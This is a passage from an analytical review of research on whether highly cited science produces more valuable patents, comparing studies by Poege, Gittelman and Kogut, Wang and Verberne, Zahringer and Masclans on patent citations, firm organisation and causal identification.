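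The stock market column gives much weaker support. The estimate turns negative when the model includes the patent's own characteristics, and is close to zero when it also includes the applicant. Adding the applicant raises the share of variation the model explains from 11% to 89%, so this measure mostly reflects which company owns the patent, and may be a poor way to tell one company's good patents from its bad ones. Even so, anyone who cites the 33% gap as evidence that excellent science makes money should add that it nearly disappears between patents of the same company.

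The association between citations and the inventors' estimates shrinks less when controls are added. With all the controls, ten times as many citations to the best paper is associated with an estimate about 23% higher. But this result comes from a smaller sample of about 5,700 patents and is no longer statistically significant.

Other research on prices, as reviewed by Poege and colleagues, is also mixed. Suzuki (2011) found that patents with science references had much higher technological value but slightly lower commercial value. Fischer and Leidinger (2014) studied patents sold at auction between 2006 and 2009 and found only weak and imprecise effects of references to papers and other non-patent documents, though most of the auctioned patents were in information technology. Both results are reasons not to treat citations as a proxy for monetary value, though neither is about the quality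 of the cited science.

Poege and colleagues also compared patents by how highly their best paper ranked in its field. In the simplest model, patents whose best paper was in the top 5% had roughly 32% more citations than those whose best paper was in the bottom 80%. Patents whose best paper fell between the top 20% and the top 10% had only about 5% more than the bottom group. The advantage therefore belongs mainly to patents that draw on the very best papers, and a study with few such patents could easily miss it.

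### Other ways of measuring the link

The link between scientific quality and patent citations remained positive when Poege and colleagues measured quality by the standing of the journal instead of by citations to individual papers. The link with stock market value was unstable with this measure.

They also checked whether the pattern came from a small number of gifted people who wrote excellent papers and then patented the results. Between 5 and 10% of patent families cited a paper by one of their own inventors or from the applicant's own institution. Leaving these out made the link slightly stronger. This agrees with Kellogg Insight's account of Ahmadpoor and Jones, in which nearly 80% of the papers that patents cite directly came from universities and other non-profit institutions, while companies owned most of the patents. The evidence is therefore mostly about companies using other people's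 science.

The link also extends to patents that cite no science but cite another patent that does. Patents one step removed from top-tenth science had about as many citations as the average patent that cites a paper directly. The link began to fade only beyond six steps. The original paper can hardly have guided an inventor so many steps away, so the more distant results may reflect which areas of technology were thriving more than the influence of any paper.

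### Differences between fields and over time

Poege and colleagues found a positive link between excellent science and valuable inventions in every broad field they examined. The link was stronger for patents in chemistry and mechanical engineering than for those in electrical engineering and instruments. It was also stronger when the cited paper was in chemistry or physics than when it was in biology, medicine or computer science.

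The search theory explains some of this. The parts of a molecule affect one another strongly, so a chemist who works by trial and error faces a huge number of combinations and should gain a lot from good theory. But living cells are at least as complicated, so the search theory seems to predict a strong link in biology too. The link may be weaker there because biologists often know that a protein matters in a disease long before they understand the rest of the system, and such incomplete knowledge may not save them many tests.

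For biotechnology, Poege and colleagues mention a study by Zahringer and colleagues (2017) that also linked higher-quality academic science with patent citations among young life science firms. The strength of the link depended on how much research the firm did itself.

The link grew slightly stronger for patents filed between 1985 and 2000, then weakened substantially, especially in the American data. Poege and colleagues don't know why. Longer reference lists may have contributed, because a famous paper in a long list is less likely to have mattered to the invention. Ke notes that references from American patents to biomedical papers doubled every 2.9 years between 1976 and 1998. The twofold gap is an average over nearly three decades, so it is probably smaller for more recent patents.

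### Whether the science causes the value

Poege and colleagues call their results "descriptive" and leave the causes to later research. Their best guess is that companies look through new science for findings that suit their products and judge those findings by their own standards, paying little attention to citation counts. If so, companies and scientists do select research by different logics, as Gittelman and Kogut argued, but they favour many of the same papers.

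Alternatively, scientists and companies may both be responding to excitement about the same topic. When a topic such as gene editing takes off, thousands of them move into it. New papers on the topic collect many citations because there are many later papers to cite them, and new patents likewise collect many citations from later patents. The average patent on the topic would cite well-known science and have many forward citations, even if the quality of the science made no difference to the invention.

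Comparing patents within a field is meant to prevent this, but the main analysis used only 34 fields of technology. Poege and colleagues repeated it with more than 600 and also controlled for the cited paper's scientific field. The link did not weaken, which counts against the alternative explanation but does not rule it out. Even 600 categories covering all technology are broad enough for a fashionable topic and an unfashionable one to share a category.

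Fame could also affect which papers a patent cites. Interviews with Belgian inventors, discussed by Ke, suggest that a patent's references can be only loosely connected to the science behind it. About half of the science references in their patents were unimportant or only background, and 30% of the patents that science had inspired contained no science references. However, a survey of American laboratory managers found that science references match what managers say about their use of public research better than references to other patents do. *Discoverability matters* (2026) notes that some researchers consider references added by examiners to be noise, while others think they often point to highly relevant earlier work.

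If inventors and lawyers mostly cite what they can easily find, making a paper easier to find should increase its patent citations even though the science stays the same. *Linking science and industry* (Dorta González, Rodríguez Caro and Dorta González, 2025) offers some evidence of this, from 117,590 papers published from 2014 to 2023 in six fields, including biochemistry, genetics and pharmacology. Patents were more likely to cite papers that were free to read, at least when the free copy was in a public repository or in a journal that also sells subscriptions. But papers in journals that are entirely free to read had fewer patent citations, so access alone can't explain the pattern. Scientists may also choose to make their best papers free, which could account for some of the extra citations. The study did not measure the value of the patents.

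Timing can partly test whether a paper's fame explains the results of Poege and colleagues. A company that files a patent soon after a paper appears can't know how famous the paper will become. If fame explained the link, the link would be weakest for patents that cite very recent papers. Poege and colleagues found the reverse. With the patent's characteristics held constant, *b₁* was 0.041 for patents that followed their best paper most quickly and 0.031 for those that took longest. The test is only partial because applicants and examiners can add citations to a patent after its filing date, when the cited paper may already be well known. Even so, it suggests that at least some companies recognised valuable findings before the papers had received most of their citations.

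## The case that people and organisation decide the outcome

The third position is that people who see uses for research findings, and firms that let them carry those findings into development, matter more than the quality of the science. When a company files a patent soon after a paper appears, someone there has presumably read the paper, or heard about it from a friend in another laboratory, and seen a use for it.

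The hypothetical firm with the gut antibody shows why this can be hard. Antibodies don't easily get inside cells, so the firm's discovery leads to a drug only if the protein that triggers inflammation sits somewhere an antibody can reach. A biologist who has worked with the protein would know whether it does, and whether the experiments used mice that become inflamed unusually easily. But she may not know whether the antibody survives storage, or whether a competitor's patent already covers it. The people who do know are usually in another department, and they can't easily judge the biology.

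### People who both publish and patent

Gittelman and Kogut compared the names on the 116 firms' patents with those on the firms' papers to find people who had both patented and published. They counted 1,170 of these patent-publishers, who made up 57% of the inventors but only 6% of the authors. These percentages imply about 2,050 inventors and 19,500 authors, and many of the authors were probably outside collaborators.

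Later patents cited a firm's patent more often when patent-publishers made up a larger share of its inventors. The coefficient was 0.25, in the same kind of exponential model as before. If the share runs from 0 to 1, a patent whose inventors all publish would get about 28% more citations than one whose inventors never do (exp(0.25) ≈ 1.28). A 10% larger share was associated with about 1.8% more citations, an elasticity of 0.18, which is over three times the size of the negative elasticity for citations to the firm's papers.

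This may mean that patent-publishers improve the inventions they work on. They may choose better problems because they follow the research, or drop a bad idea sooner because they understand why it fails. But a sensible manager also gives the most promising project to the best scientists, who are likely to be the ones who publish. In that case, the patent would have done well with a different team, and the coefficient partly measures the manager's ability to recognise a good project.

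Another difficulty is that people count as patent-publishers only once they have both a patent and a paper, so a good project could turn an ordinary inventor into a patent-publisher. A team that discovers a new mechanism has something to publish as well as something to patent, while a team that makes a small improvement to an existing test may get only the patent.

A better test would compare an inventor's patents from before and after her first paper. Another would look at projects where an inventor who also publishes left for a reason unrelated to the work, such as an illness or a move to another city. If those projects then produced weaker patents than similar projects that kept their teams, the difference would be much harder to attribute to the manager's choice of project. The coefficient of 0.25 is compatible with a real effect of inventors who publish, but it doesn't establish how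 large that effect is.

### Rewarding two kinds of work

A firm that wants the same people to publish and patent needs them to divide their time between two jobs. Suppose a biologist can spend the next month finishing a paper or finding out why a drug candidate breaks down in the liver. If the firm promotes people only for their papers, she will probably finish the paper. If it pays a bonus only for progress on drugs, she will work on the liver problem, and after a few years she may no longer know what other scientists are doing.

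The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom developed a general theory of such cases. When two tasks compete for a worker's effort, a strong reward for one pulls effort away from the other, so a firm that rewards one strongly should reward the other strongly too. Cockburn and colleagues write that firms will "balance" the incentives. A firm can also balance them by keeping both weak and trusting its scientists to divide their own time.

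In *Balancing Incentives*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (1999) tested this prediction on drug companies, which rewarded basic research with promotion and successful applied research with more money for further work. Companies that tied promotion strongly to basic research also rewarded applied success more strongly, as the theory predicts. The budget reward was weaker in companies that set research budgets centrally, so a team there that does well on a drug may see little of the benefit.

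These results describe how companies reward their researchers, and they don't establish that balanced companies invent better drugs. A rich company might reward everything generously, which would produce the same pattern. Still, if publishing were only a perk for staff, companies that cared most about products would have little reason to promote people for it. The pattern suggests that at least some drug companies regard basic research as part of the job.

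Whether a firm allows publishing also affects who takes the job. The pay cut that Stern measured at firms that allow it was an average, which can hide large differences between people. *The Price of Silence*, a later study, surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists about industry jobs that allow or restrict publishing. It reports that the extra pay they wanted for giving up publishing varied widely, and some wanted none. Those who valued papers mainly as a way to get their next job asked for less than those who wanted to advance knowledge. More able and better-trained scientists asked for more.

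A firm that bans publishing therefore has to pay the most to attract the ablest scientists, or hire those who don't mind the ban. Some of those who don't mind may be excellent at developing products. But if patent-publishers improve inventions, a ban could harm a firm's patents by leading these scientists to work elsewhere, even if no outsider would have read the firm's papers. This complicates the distinction between publishing to recruit and publishing to learn, because a firm may learn by recruiting the right people.

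Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) compare universities, where scientists are paid less but may use their freedom to choose prestigious projects with little immediate economic value, with firms, which pay more and can tell scientists what to work on. Which arrangement is better depends on how far the research is from a product. Most early-stage ideas will fail before anyone earns money from them, so keeping research costs low probably matters more at that point. Close to the market, a month spent on the wrong problem is expensive, so control over projects probably matters more. A biotechnology firm usually has projects at both stages, so a single rule about publishing is unlikely to suit all of them.

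### What a firm's own research adds

If having the right people matters most, the same outside science should be worth more to some firms than to others. *Academic knowledge quality differentials and the quality of firm innovation* (Zahringer, Kolympiris and Kalaitzandonakes, 2017) tested this on 434 American life science firms and their 8,908 patents. All the firms had won grants from a federal programme for small companies, and half were about two years old or younger at the time. Firms this young rarely have large research departments, so they depend heavily on what they can learn from universities.

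Zahringer and colleagues divided each patent's citations from later patents by the average for patents in the sample granted in the same year, so an average patent scores 1. They judged the science behind a patent by the average number of citations to the articles it listed and by the impact factor of the journals, which is roughly how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. They used a program to rate each firm's own papers, based on titles and abstracts, from 1 for applied technology to 4 for basic science. They then averaged the ratings for each firm and gave firms with no papers a 0.

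Patents that listed more journal articles scored higher, whatever kind of research the firm did. Each extra article went with an increase of about 0.004 in the patent's score. The average patent listed 25 articles, which would add up to about 0.1, or a tenth of an average patent's citations.

Patents that drew on higher-impact journals received more citations, but only at firms whose own papers were closer to basic science. For firms rated 0 on this measure, the link was too weak to distinguish from zero. Zahringer and colleagues suggest that the best science is harder to understand, so a firm benefits from it only if its staff do similar work. This applies the idea of absorptive capacity to the quality of outside science. Most of the science did come from outside, as the firms' employees had written at most 7.6% of the articles their patents cited.

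One weakness of the result is that it appeared with journal impact but not with citations to the individual articles, although both are supposed to measure scientific quality. Zahringer and colleagues think citations may depend too much on other things, such as an author's fame. That's possible, but a finding that appears with only one of two reasonable measures is more likely to be due to chance than one that appears with both.

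The other problem is that the scale gives firms without papers a 0. Most of the firms had published nothing, so the scale partly measures whether a firm publishes, not only whether its research is basic or applied. Firms that publish may also have better-trained staff or more money to follow up a difficult idea. Zahringer and colleagues used firm fixed effects, but these can't remove an advantage that helps only with difficult science, such as a chief scientist who would read widely even if the firm published nothing.

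Patents that a firm owned jointly with a university had fewer citations than its other patents, so working formally with academics doesn't seem to replace having scientists in the firm. But universities may have shared mostly in early inventions that were far from a product, which would make the comparison unfair. Firms whose own papers had more citations had better patents, which is the opposite of what Gittelman and Kogut found.

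### Promising papers that firms pass over

A firm whose staff are good at reading research should be able to recognise a useful paper from an unknown laboratory. To test whether firms do, researchers need a measure of how useful a paper looked when it came out that doesn't depend on who wrote it. Masclans, Hasan and Cohen (2024), in *Measuring the Commercial Potential of Science*, trained a language model to estimate this from the abstract alone.

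Masclans and colleagues began with SciBERT, a model that other researchers had trained on 1.14 million scientific articles. They trained it further to distinguish 10,000 abstracts of papers that at least one renewed patent had cited from 10,000 abstracts of papers that no renewed patent had cited. They used renewal as a sign that the invention was valuable. The resulting model can give any new abstract a score between 0 and 1, which they call its commercial potential.

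They trained a separate model for each year from 2000 to 2020, using only patent data from earlier years. The 2020 model, for example, was trained on papers published between 2006 and 2015 and on patents and renewals up to 2019. Training on later patents could have given the model information about which topics were about to succeed.

The models had an average AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.82. This means that if one paper is chosen at random from those cited by a renewed patent and another from those cited by no renewed patent, a model gives the first paper the higher score about 82% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and a perfect model 100%.

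Masclans and colleagues then scored 5.2 million papers from 126 American research universities. Renewed patents cited 15.56% of the papers in the top quarter by score and 0.72% of those in the bottom quarter, a 21-fold difference. Even in the top quarter, about 84% of papers were not cited by any renewed patent. To check whether the model was just responding to commercial language, they had ChatGPT rewrite 50,000 abstracts to sound more commercial, and the scores did not change significantly.

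They also tested the score at one university's technology transfer office, which patents and licenses inventions by the university's staff. About 25% of papers in the top quarter by score were linked to an invention that a researcher had reported to the office, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. But among the inventions the office chose to invest in, the score no longer predicted which would lead to licences, start-ups or revenue. The office's staff may already have noticed most of what the model could detect, which would fit the view that informed people can pick out usable science. This test is weak, though, because inventions that reach this stage have similar scores.

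Masclans and colleagues used the scores to compare papers that looked equally promising but came from different sources. They called a researcher, journal or institution commercially prominent if it was in the top 20% for how often patents had cited its earlier papers. The table shows the chance that a renewed patent cites a paper whose score is in the top quarter.

| Source of the paper | Commercially prominent | Less prominent |
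|---|---|---|
| Institution | 14.65% | 12.26% |
| Journal | 16.29% | 9.35% |
| Researcher | 17.19% | 10.14% |

Firms seem to follow prominent researchers more than prestigious universities. The summary for managers in the journal version of the study by Masclans and colleagues (2025) emphasises that firms favour research from prestigious universities over equally promising work from less prominent ones. But the gap between universities is fairly small, and it was no longer statistically significant once the model included the researchers' prominence.

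Masclans and colleagues also found that, among the top tenth of papers by score, researchers without commercial prominence wrote 64% of those that no renewed patent cited, and less prominent institutions produced 79% of them. These figures are weaker evidence of neglect than they appear, because most researchers and institutions are, by definition, not prominent. They would probably account for most of the unused papers even if firms ignored prominence.

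The comparison in the table is more convincing, but it assumes that papers with the same score are equally promising, and an abstract leaves out a lot. A prominent researcher's results may be more reliable, or she may be willing to spend a week at the firm showing its staff how to repeat the experiment. She may have founded the firm. In these cases the firm gains something by choosing her work, and her advantage is an example of people carrying science into products. The model was also trained on what firms had used in the past, so if they have always neglected a certain kind of work, it will give that work low scores. The true number of missed opportunities could therefore be higher or lower than the comparison suggests.

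### Esteem as a guide to use

The prominence in the table is based on patents, so a researcher can have a lot of it without being famous among scientists. Masclans and colleagues measured scientific prominence separately, using citations from other papers. With the score and the other kinds of prominence held constant, a researcher's scientific prominence made almost no difference to whether a renewed patent cited the paper. For universities, the two kinds are too closely correlated (0.99) to separate reliably.

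A journal's scientific prominence was a misleading guide to whether renewed patents would cite its papers. Among papers with very low scores, those in journals that scientists cite heavily were slightly more likely to be cited by a renewed patent, but among papers with high scores they were less likely. At a score of 0.9, the model's estimates imply that a paper in a scientifically prominent journal was about 3.6 percentage points less likely to be cited by a renewed patent than a similar paper elsewhere. This compares journals with the same commercial prominence, so it doesn't mean that companies avoid famous journals in general.

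Masclans and colleagues trained a second set of models to predict whether a paper would receive more than 16 citations from other papers. The correlation between this prediction and commercial potential was only 0.22, close to the weak link Ke found between actual citations from papers and from patents. Adding the prediction to the model barely improved how well it explained which papers patents would cite.

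In the university's records, inventions by scientists with highly cited work were more likely than others to receive investment from the transfer office and licences from firms, even when the papers behind them had the same commercial potential. But the analysis didn't account for how often patents had cited the scientists' earlier work, so the difference may reflect their record of useful inventions rather than their fame.

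Someone looking for usable science would therefore do better to read the abstract and check whether industry has used the author's earlier work than to rely on citation counts or the journal's name. This is consistent with what Zahringer and colleagues found about high-impact journals, because they studied the quality of patents after firms had chosen their science, while Masclans and colleagues studied which papers get chosen. A journal's reputation could be a poor way to find useful papers and still indicate which of the chosen papers will most benefit a well-prepared firm.

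None of this directly shows that people inside the firm make the difference, since the scores describe papers and the prominence describes their authors. But the third position makes a testable prediction. If patent-publishers can judge a paper by its content, firms with many of them should depend less on famous names, and those firms' patents should show a smaller gap between prominent and less prominent researchers. Masclans and colleagues have made their scores public, so testing this would only require matching inventors with authors at each firm, as Gittelman and Kogut did for 116 firms.

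## Why the patent studies reach different results

Gittelman and Kogut found that highly cited science was associated with less cited patents, while Poege and colleagues found that it was associated with more cited ones. Much of the disagreement comes from the two teams asking slightly different questions. The rest is harder to explain, because one of Gittelman and Kogut's tests is very close to what Poege and colleagues did and still gives the opposite result.

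### A firm's own papers and the papers its patents cite

Gittelman and Kogut's main model relates the papers a firm writes to the patents it owns. Poege and colleagues relate each patent to the best paper it cites, whoever wrote it. These approaches can easily give different results, since firms' patents draw mostly on research done outside the firm.

Two hypothetical firms have ten patents each. Firm A writes the more famous papers, but Firm B makes more use of excellent university research.

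| | Patents citing excellent science | Patents citing ordinary science | Average citations per patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A (its own papers average 40 citations) | 2 patents with 12 citations each | 8 patents with 4 citations each | 5.6 |
| Firm B (its own papers average 10 citations) | 6 patents with 12 citations each | 4 patents with 4 citations each | 8.8 |

The same 20 patents can give different results depending on whether a study compares firms or individual patents. The firm with the famous papers has the weaker patents, but patents that cite excellent science are cited three times as often as the rest.

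Poege and colleagues also ran their model on patents whose best paper came from one of the inventors or from the applicant's own institution. With the patent's characteristics held constant, the coefficient was 0.040, compared with 0.033 when they excluded those patents. Ten times as many citations to the best paper went with about 10% more citations to the patent if the paper was in-house, and about 8% more if it wasn't. An organisation's own excellent science seems to help its patents at least as much as outside science does, provided it gets into a patent.

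This doesn't refute the result for the 116 firms, because Gittelman and Kogut's average includes every paper a firm published, and many of those papers probably never led to a patent. Many of the self-citing inventors in the larger study may also be university scientists. But the larger study's result does suggest that if famous papers harm a firm's patents, they probably harm the ones that don't use them, for instance because writing the papers took up people's time.

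### The test that still conflicts

Gittelman and Kogut's second test compared patents that cited 106 famous papers with patents that cited 106 little-known controls. Poege and colleagues made much the same comparison. Yet Gittelman and Kogut's coefficient of −0.81 implies that a patent citing a famous paper received only about 44% as many later citations as one citing a control.

This is an average per patent, and the total can go the other way. As an illustration, suppose the 44 patents that cited control papers had 10 later citations each. The 10 is invented, but the other numbers come from the test. The 232 patents that cited famous papers would then have about 4.4 each, which makes roughly 1,030 citations in total, against 440 for the control patents. Spread over the original papers, that is 9.7 later citations for each famous paper and 4.2 for each control. For the totals to be equal,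 the coefficient would have to be about −1.66, twice as large as the one they found. (A later patent that cites two of the 232 counts twice here, so the total overstates the number of separate inventions that followed.)

A firm choosing which paper to build its next product on should care about the average, but a government choosing which research to fund should probably care more about the total. Highly cited papers have the higher total even in Gittelman and Kogut's data.

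However, the total doesn't resolve the conflict, because the twofold gap that Poege and colleagues report is also an average per patent. The average patent drawing on famous science did much worse in one study and much better in the other.

### Comparing the samples and methods

*Comparing patent in-text and front-page references to science* (Wang and Verberne, 2024) covers the same industry as Gittelman and Kogut, with a much larger sample of 33,337 American biotechnology patents. It distinguishes papers listed on a patent's front page, where applicants and examiners record prior art, from papers mentioned in the text.

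| Study | Patents | Measure of scientific quality | Link with later patent citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gittelman and Kogut, main model | About 1,200 biotechnology patents, 1992–95 | Average citations to the firm's own papers | Negative |
| Gittelman and Kogut, matched papers | 276 patents citing the chosen papers | Famous paper or control paper | Negative |
| Poege and colleagues | 4.8 million families in all fields, filed 1985–2012 | Citations to the best paper cited | Positive |
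| Wang and Verberne | 33,337 biotechnology patents, granted 2006–10 | Average citations to the papers cited | None in the text, weakly positive on the front page |

Studying biotechnology rather than all fields is unlikely, by itself, to turn a positive link into a negative one. Wang and Verberne's front-page results for biotechnology are similar to those for all fields. When the papers cited on a patent's front page had ten times as many citations on average, the patent had between 6% and 12% more citations, depending on what else was in the model. Poege and colleagues' figure for all fields, with roughly similar controls, was 9%. Their link was also strongest in chemistry, at about 15%, and the classification they used counts biotechnology as part of chemistry.

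The period doesn't explain Gittelman and Kogut's result either. In the large study, the link between highly cited research and valuable patents grew slightly stronger until about 2000 and then weakened, so their patents come from years when it should have been relatively easy to find. The later decline may be one reason why Wang and Verberne's estimates are small.

Another possible explanation is that the few little-known papers that patents cite are unusually useful. But the same should then be true in the data of Poege and colleagues, where patents drawing on the least cited papers did no better than patents that cite no science. Perhaps obscure papers are more useful to inventors in biotechnology than in other fields, but nobody has shown this.

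The small sample is a more serious problem. Wang and Verberne's patents had 3.8 later citations on average, with a standard deviation of 8.2, and one patent had 549. If the patents in Gittelman and Kogut's test varied as much, the average of a random 44 of them could easily be from about 1.3 to 6.2. A single patent with 100 citations would raise that average by more than 2. The 232 patents also cite only 106 papers. Many of them therefore share a paper and a topic, so they provide less evidence than 232 unrelated patents would.

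Whether a patent is scored by its best paper or by the average of all its papers matters less than it might seem. Suppose a patent cites one paper with 300 citations and nine with 10 each. Its best paper scores 300, but its average is only 39. In a simple graph, Poege and colleagues found a clearly weaker link with the average than with the best paper. But once they held the number of references and other characteristics constant, both coefficients were positive and similar, at 0.042 for the average and 0.037 for the best paper.

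Patent age is harder to rule out. New patents can keep citing a famous paper for many years, but may soon stop citing a little-known one. The patents citing famous papers could therefore be younger on average and have had less time to collect citations. If a study counts citations up to a single date and doesn't fully adjust for age, the famous papers will look worse than they are. Poege and colleagues avoid this by counting citations in the five years after each patent's first filing.

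Slow recognition of patents based on famous science can't be the general reason why a study would find a negative link, because a positive link appeared even with the same five-year limit. That limit is short, especially since patent offices don't publish applications immediately. Slow recognition might still matter for drugs, which take longer to develop than most products.

The most likely explanations for the −0.81 are chance, differences in age, and something peculiar to those 212 papers. Researchers could find out more with fairly little work by applying the newer method to the patents of the 116 firms. The large study's database should include nearly all of these patents, as it covers families with a patent granted in the United States and first filed between 1985 and 2012. A positive link would mean that the studies disagree because the two teams measured things differently, and a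 negative one would mean that the firms are unusual in some way.

Wang and Verberne found some support for Gittelman and Kogut. When they compared patents belonging to the same company, using the references in the patents' text, patents that drew on more highly cited papers had fewer later citations. The link also turned negative when they left out references to a patent owner's own papers. These results show that a negative link can appear in a biotechnology sample more than twenty times as large as Gittelman and Kogut's, but they aren't a clean replication, because Gittelman and Kogut's evidence came mainly from differences between firms and was weak within them.

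Wang and Verberne suggest that knowledge spreads between projects in the same company. A team might learn something from an excellent paper while working on one drug, and colleagues might apply it to another drug whose patent never mentions the paper. That would explain why good science makes no visible difference between two patents of the same company, but not why the patent citing the better science does worse.

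### What patent citations measure

All these comparisons use citations from later patents as the main sign of an invention's value. *Patent Citations as a Measure of Knowledge Flows*, which Alcácer and Gittelman (2006) wrote after American patents began to show who had added each citation, gives reason for caution. Alcácer and Gittelman found that examiners had inserted two-thirds of the citations on the average patent, and every citation on 40% of patents. (Nelson refers to the same study for a much lower figure, up to 40% of the citations in a patent. He may have confused the two numbers.)

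Citations added by examiners can still indicate a patent's value, since an examiner who repeatedly cites the same patent is finding that newer inventions resemble it. Random errors in the citation count would make a link with scientific quality harder to detect, but they wouldn't create or reverse one. To reverse a link, the errors would have to be worse for patents that draw on famous science. Citations from the European Patent Office, which all came from examiners, showed a larger gap between good and poor science than the American ones did.

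Citation habits that differ between companies are a bigger problem because they don't average out. In *Applicant and examiner citations in U.S. patents*, Alcácer, Gittelman and Sampat (2009) looked at all American patents granted from 2001 to 2003 and concluded that the practices of individual firms, especially those that file many patents, strongly influence citation data. A small firm could collect more citations than an equally inventive one elsewhere because a company in its field writes very long reference lists. With only 116 firms, a few such cases could affect the result.

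Patent citations also miss some uses of an invention. Nelson compared patents, licences and publications that built on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining DNA from different sources that much of the biotechnology industry grew out of. Direct patent citations greatly understated how widely the technique had spread. Some companies that paid for a licence on a product didn't cite the patent, either because they never patented the product or because they left the reference out. He argues that licences are a better record of use, because the owner has an incentive to track down every user and a company won't normally pay for a technology it doesn't need.

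Patent citations could substantially undervalue patents that draw on famous papers, if those papers tend to lead to general techniques. A patent on a general laboratory technique may have hundreds of users, most of whom never file a related patent, whereas a patent on one variant of an antibody may have few users but be cited in the patents of all its competitors. I know of no study that tests this, though the licence records of a few large universities might be enough.

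*Patent Value and Citations* (Abrams, Akcigit and Grennan, 2013) reports that citations rose with revenue up to a point and then fell, so the most valuable patents had fewer citations than those of moderate value. It used revenue figures for tens of thousands of patents owned by non-practising entities, companies that earn money from patents without making the products. Outsiders can't easily check the result, because the data are proprietary, as Written Description's *Abrams et al. on Patent Value and Citations* (2014) points out. Patents owned by such companies may also differ from a drug developer's.

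Abrams and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing productive patents from strategic ones. A strategic patent is valuable largely because it hinders competitors, and if competitors leave the field, there are fewer later patents to cite it. They found more strategic patents among inventors in rapidly developing fields, which presumably included biotechnology in the early 1990s.

If this holds for biotechnology, a low citation count could mean that a patent is either nearly worthless or very valuable. So we can't tell from the −0.81 whether patents on famous science earned less. The twofold gap in the large study is also less impressive, since it could reflect a difference between poor patents and middling ones. As Abrams and colleagues note, most of the total value of patents lies at the top, where citations are least reliable.

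Studies that measure monetary value directly also disagree. In Suzuki's study, patents with science references had higher technical but slightly lower commercial value, while Wang and Verberne found almost the reverse in biotechnology. Their patents that mentioned science in the text had more than twice the stock market value of those that didn't. Among the patents that mentioned science, those whose papers had ten times as many citations were worth about 18% more but weren't cited more by other patents. The difference in value was no longer statistically significant between patents of the same company, so it may mostly reflect that companies with valuable patents read well-known papers.

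### References in the text and on the front page

The science references also pose a problem, because a patent's front page and its text cite documents for different reasons. The front page lists documents that bear on whether the invention is new. The text is more like a scientific article, and mentions whatever the inventors used or want to explain. For example, the text of a patent on a gut antibody might refer to the paper reporting the protein's discovery and to the method for growing the cells, while the front page lists papers on similar antibodies.

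Patents mostly cite different papers in their text than on their front pages. Wang and Verberne found 860,879 references to papers in the text of the patents they studied and 637,570 on the front pages, but only 173,281 appeared in both. They consider the text a less biased record of the science behind an invention, and earlier research they review supports this. For example, what a company's research manager says about its use of science agrees more closely with the number of science references in the text of its patents than with the number on the front pages.

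Well-known papers are also more likely to appear on a patent's front page. Among the papers mentioned in a patent's text, one with ten times as many citations had about 16% higher odds of also appearing on the front page. This difference fell to about 2% when Wang and Verberne accounted for the journal's standing. Applicants and examiners probably favour well-known papers because they know the prominent journals and because leaving out such a paper is risky.

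This bias could affect Poege and colleagues' results because they used references from patents' front pages and examiners' search reports. An applicant who expects a patent to be valuable has good reason to pay for a thorough search, which will find more of the famous papers. The patent's value would then cause the famous references. Holding the number of references constant removes only some of this bias, because a thorough search can also change which papers are cited.

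Gittelman and Kogut almost certainly used front-page references too, because extracting references from the text of thousands of patents has only recently become practical. The bias therefore can't explain why they got a different answer, but it is a reason to think the true link in biotechnology is weaker than the front-page estimates suggest.

### Firms choose the science they use

Even perfect measures would leave the question of cause, because companies decide which papers to build on. The gap between patents that use excellent science and patents that don't has two parts:

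*observed gap = effect of the science + gap there would have been anyway*

In the large study, patents in the top tenth for scientific quality had about 10 citations and those in the bottom tenth about 5. Suppose the companies behind the top patents had better staff and more money, and their patents would have received 8 citations even with ordinary science. The science would then account for 2 of the 5 extra citations. Researchers can't observe how many citations the same patents would have received with ordinary science, so they can't calculate the effect of the science directly.

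The bias could also run the other way. If companies use exciting new science mainly in projects that are unlikely to succeed, those patents would have done badly anyway, and a simple comparison will make the science look useless or harmful. Comparing patents within one company removes lasting differences between companies, but not differences between that company's safe and risky projects.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by studying simultaneous discoveries, which two teams make independently and publish at about the same time. Suppose two laboratories each show that a protein triggers gut inflammation, and one paper appears in a famous journal while the other appears in a specialist one. If patents cite the first paper much more often, the discovery can't be the reason, because both papers report it. Michaël Bikard, a management scholar, has used such pairs to study how inventors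 use science. In 2022, Matt Marx and David Hsu used them to study which academic discoveries lead to start-ups. The pairs let them compare teams of scientists without guessing how promising each discovery was.

The method is well suited to testing the influence of factors other than the discovery itself, such as the journal, the authors' reputation, or their industry contacts. Since the two papers in a pair contain roughly the same science, the method can't show on its own whether better science leads to better inventions, but it can measure how much fame contributes. If patents citing the more famous paper of each pair turned out to be much more valuable than those citing the other, a good part of the twofold gap would probably be due to who picks up famous papers rather than what the papers contain.

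Comparing two papers that report the same discovery is difficult in practice because one may have better data than the other, and a patent can cite both. Simultaneous discoveries are also probably most common where many teams are working toward the same goal, so the results may not apply to a finding that nobody else was looking for.

To test the effect of the science itself, researchers need something that changes which science a company can use without changing anything else about it. One possibility is the unexpected death of a professor whose laboratory worked closely with several companies. Researchers could follow each company's patents for ten years before and after the death, and compare companies that lost a highly cited partner with those that lost a less cited one. They should count renewals, licence income and approved drugs as well as citations, and include projects that never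 reached a patent, as far as the companies' records allow.

If excellent science leads to valuable inventions, companies should suffer more when a highly cited professor they work with dies than when a less cited one does. If scientists and markets reward different work, the professor's citations should make little difference, and if they reward conflicting work, companies that lose a highly cited partner might even do better afterwards. If people and organisation decide the outcome, the damage should depend mostly on whether the company still employs someone who worked with the professor and understands the research. Such deaths are rare, so finding enough of them would take many years of data from several countries.

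## Whether highly cited biomedical findings can be reproduced and developed

A patent can cite a finding that later turns out to be wrong, and other patents can cite that patent before anyone notices. Patent counts are therefore weak evidence that the science behind an invention was reliable. This matters a lot in medicine, because a drug based on a false finding will almost certainly fail.

Suppose the hypothetical firm's paper on gut inflammation rests on experiments with one strain of mouse. Other biologists can cite it as soon as it appears, because it is new and gives them ideas for their own experiments. But a drug programme needs the protein to trigger inflammation in other mice, in laboratories with no stake in the result, and eventually in people. If it does so only in the original strain, the paper may still become famous, but the antibody won't help anyone.

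A false finding can take a long time to lose its appeal, even once other scientists try to extend it. Errington, Iorns and colleagues (2014) write in *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research* that many people assume later work has reproduced the finding it builds on, although researchers rarely perform or publish direct replications.

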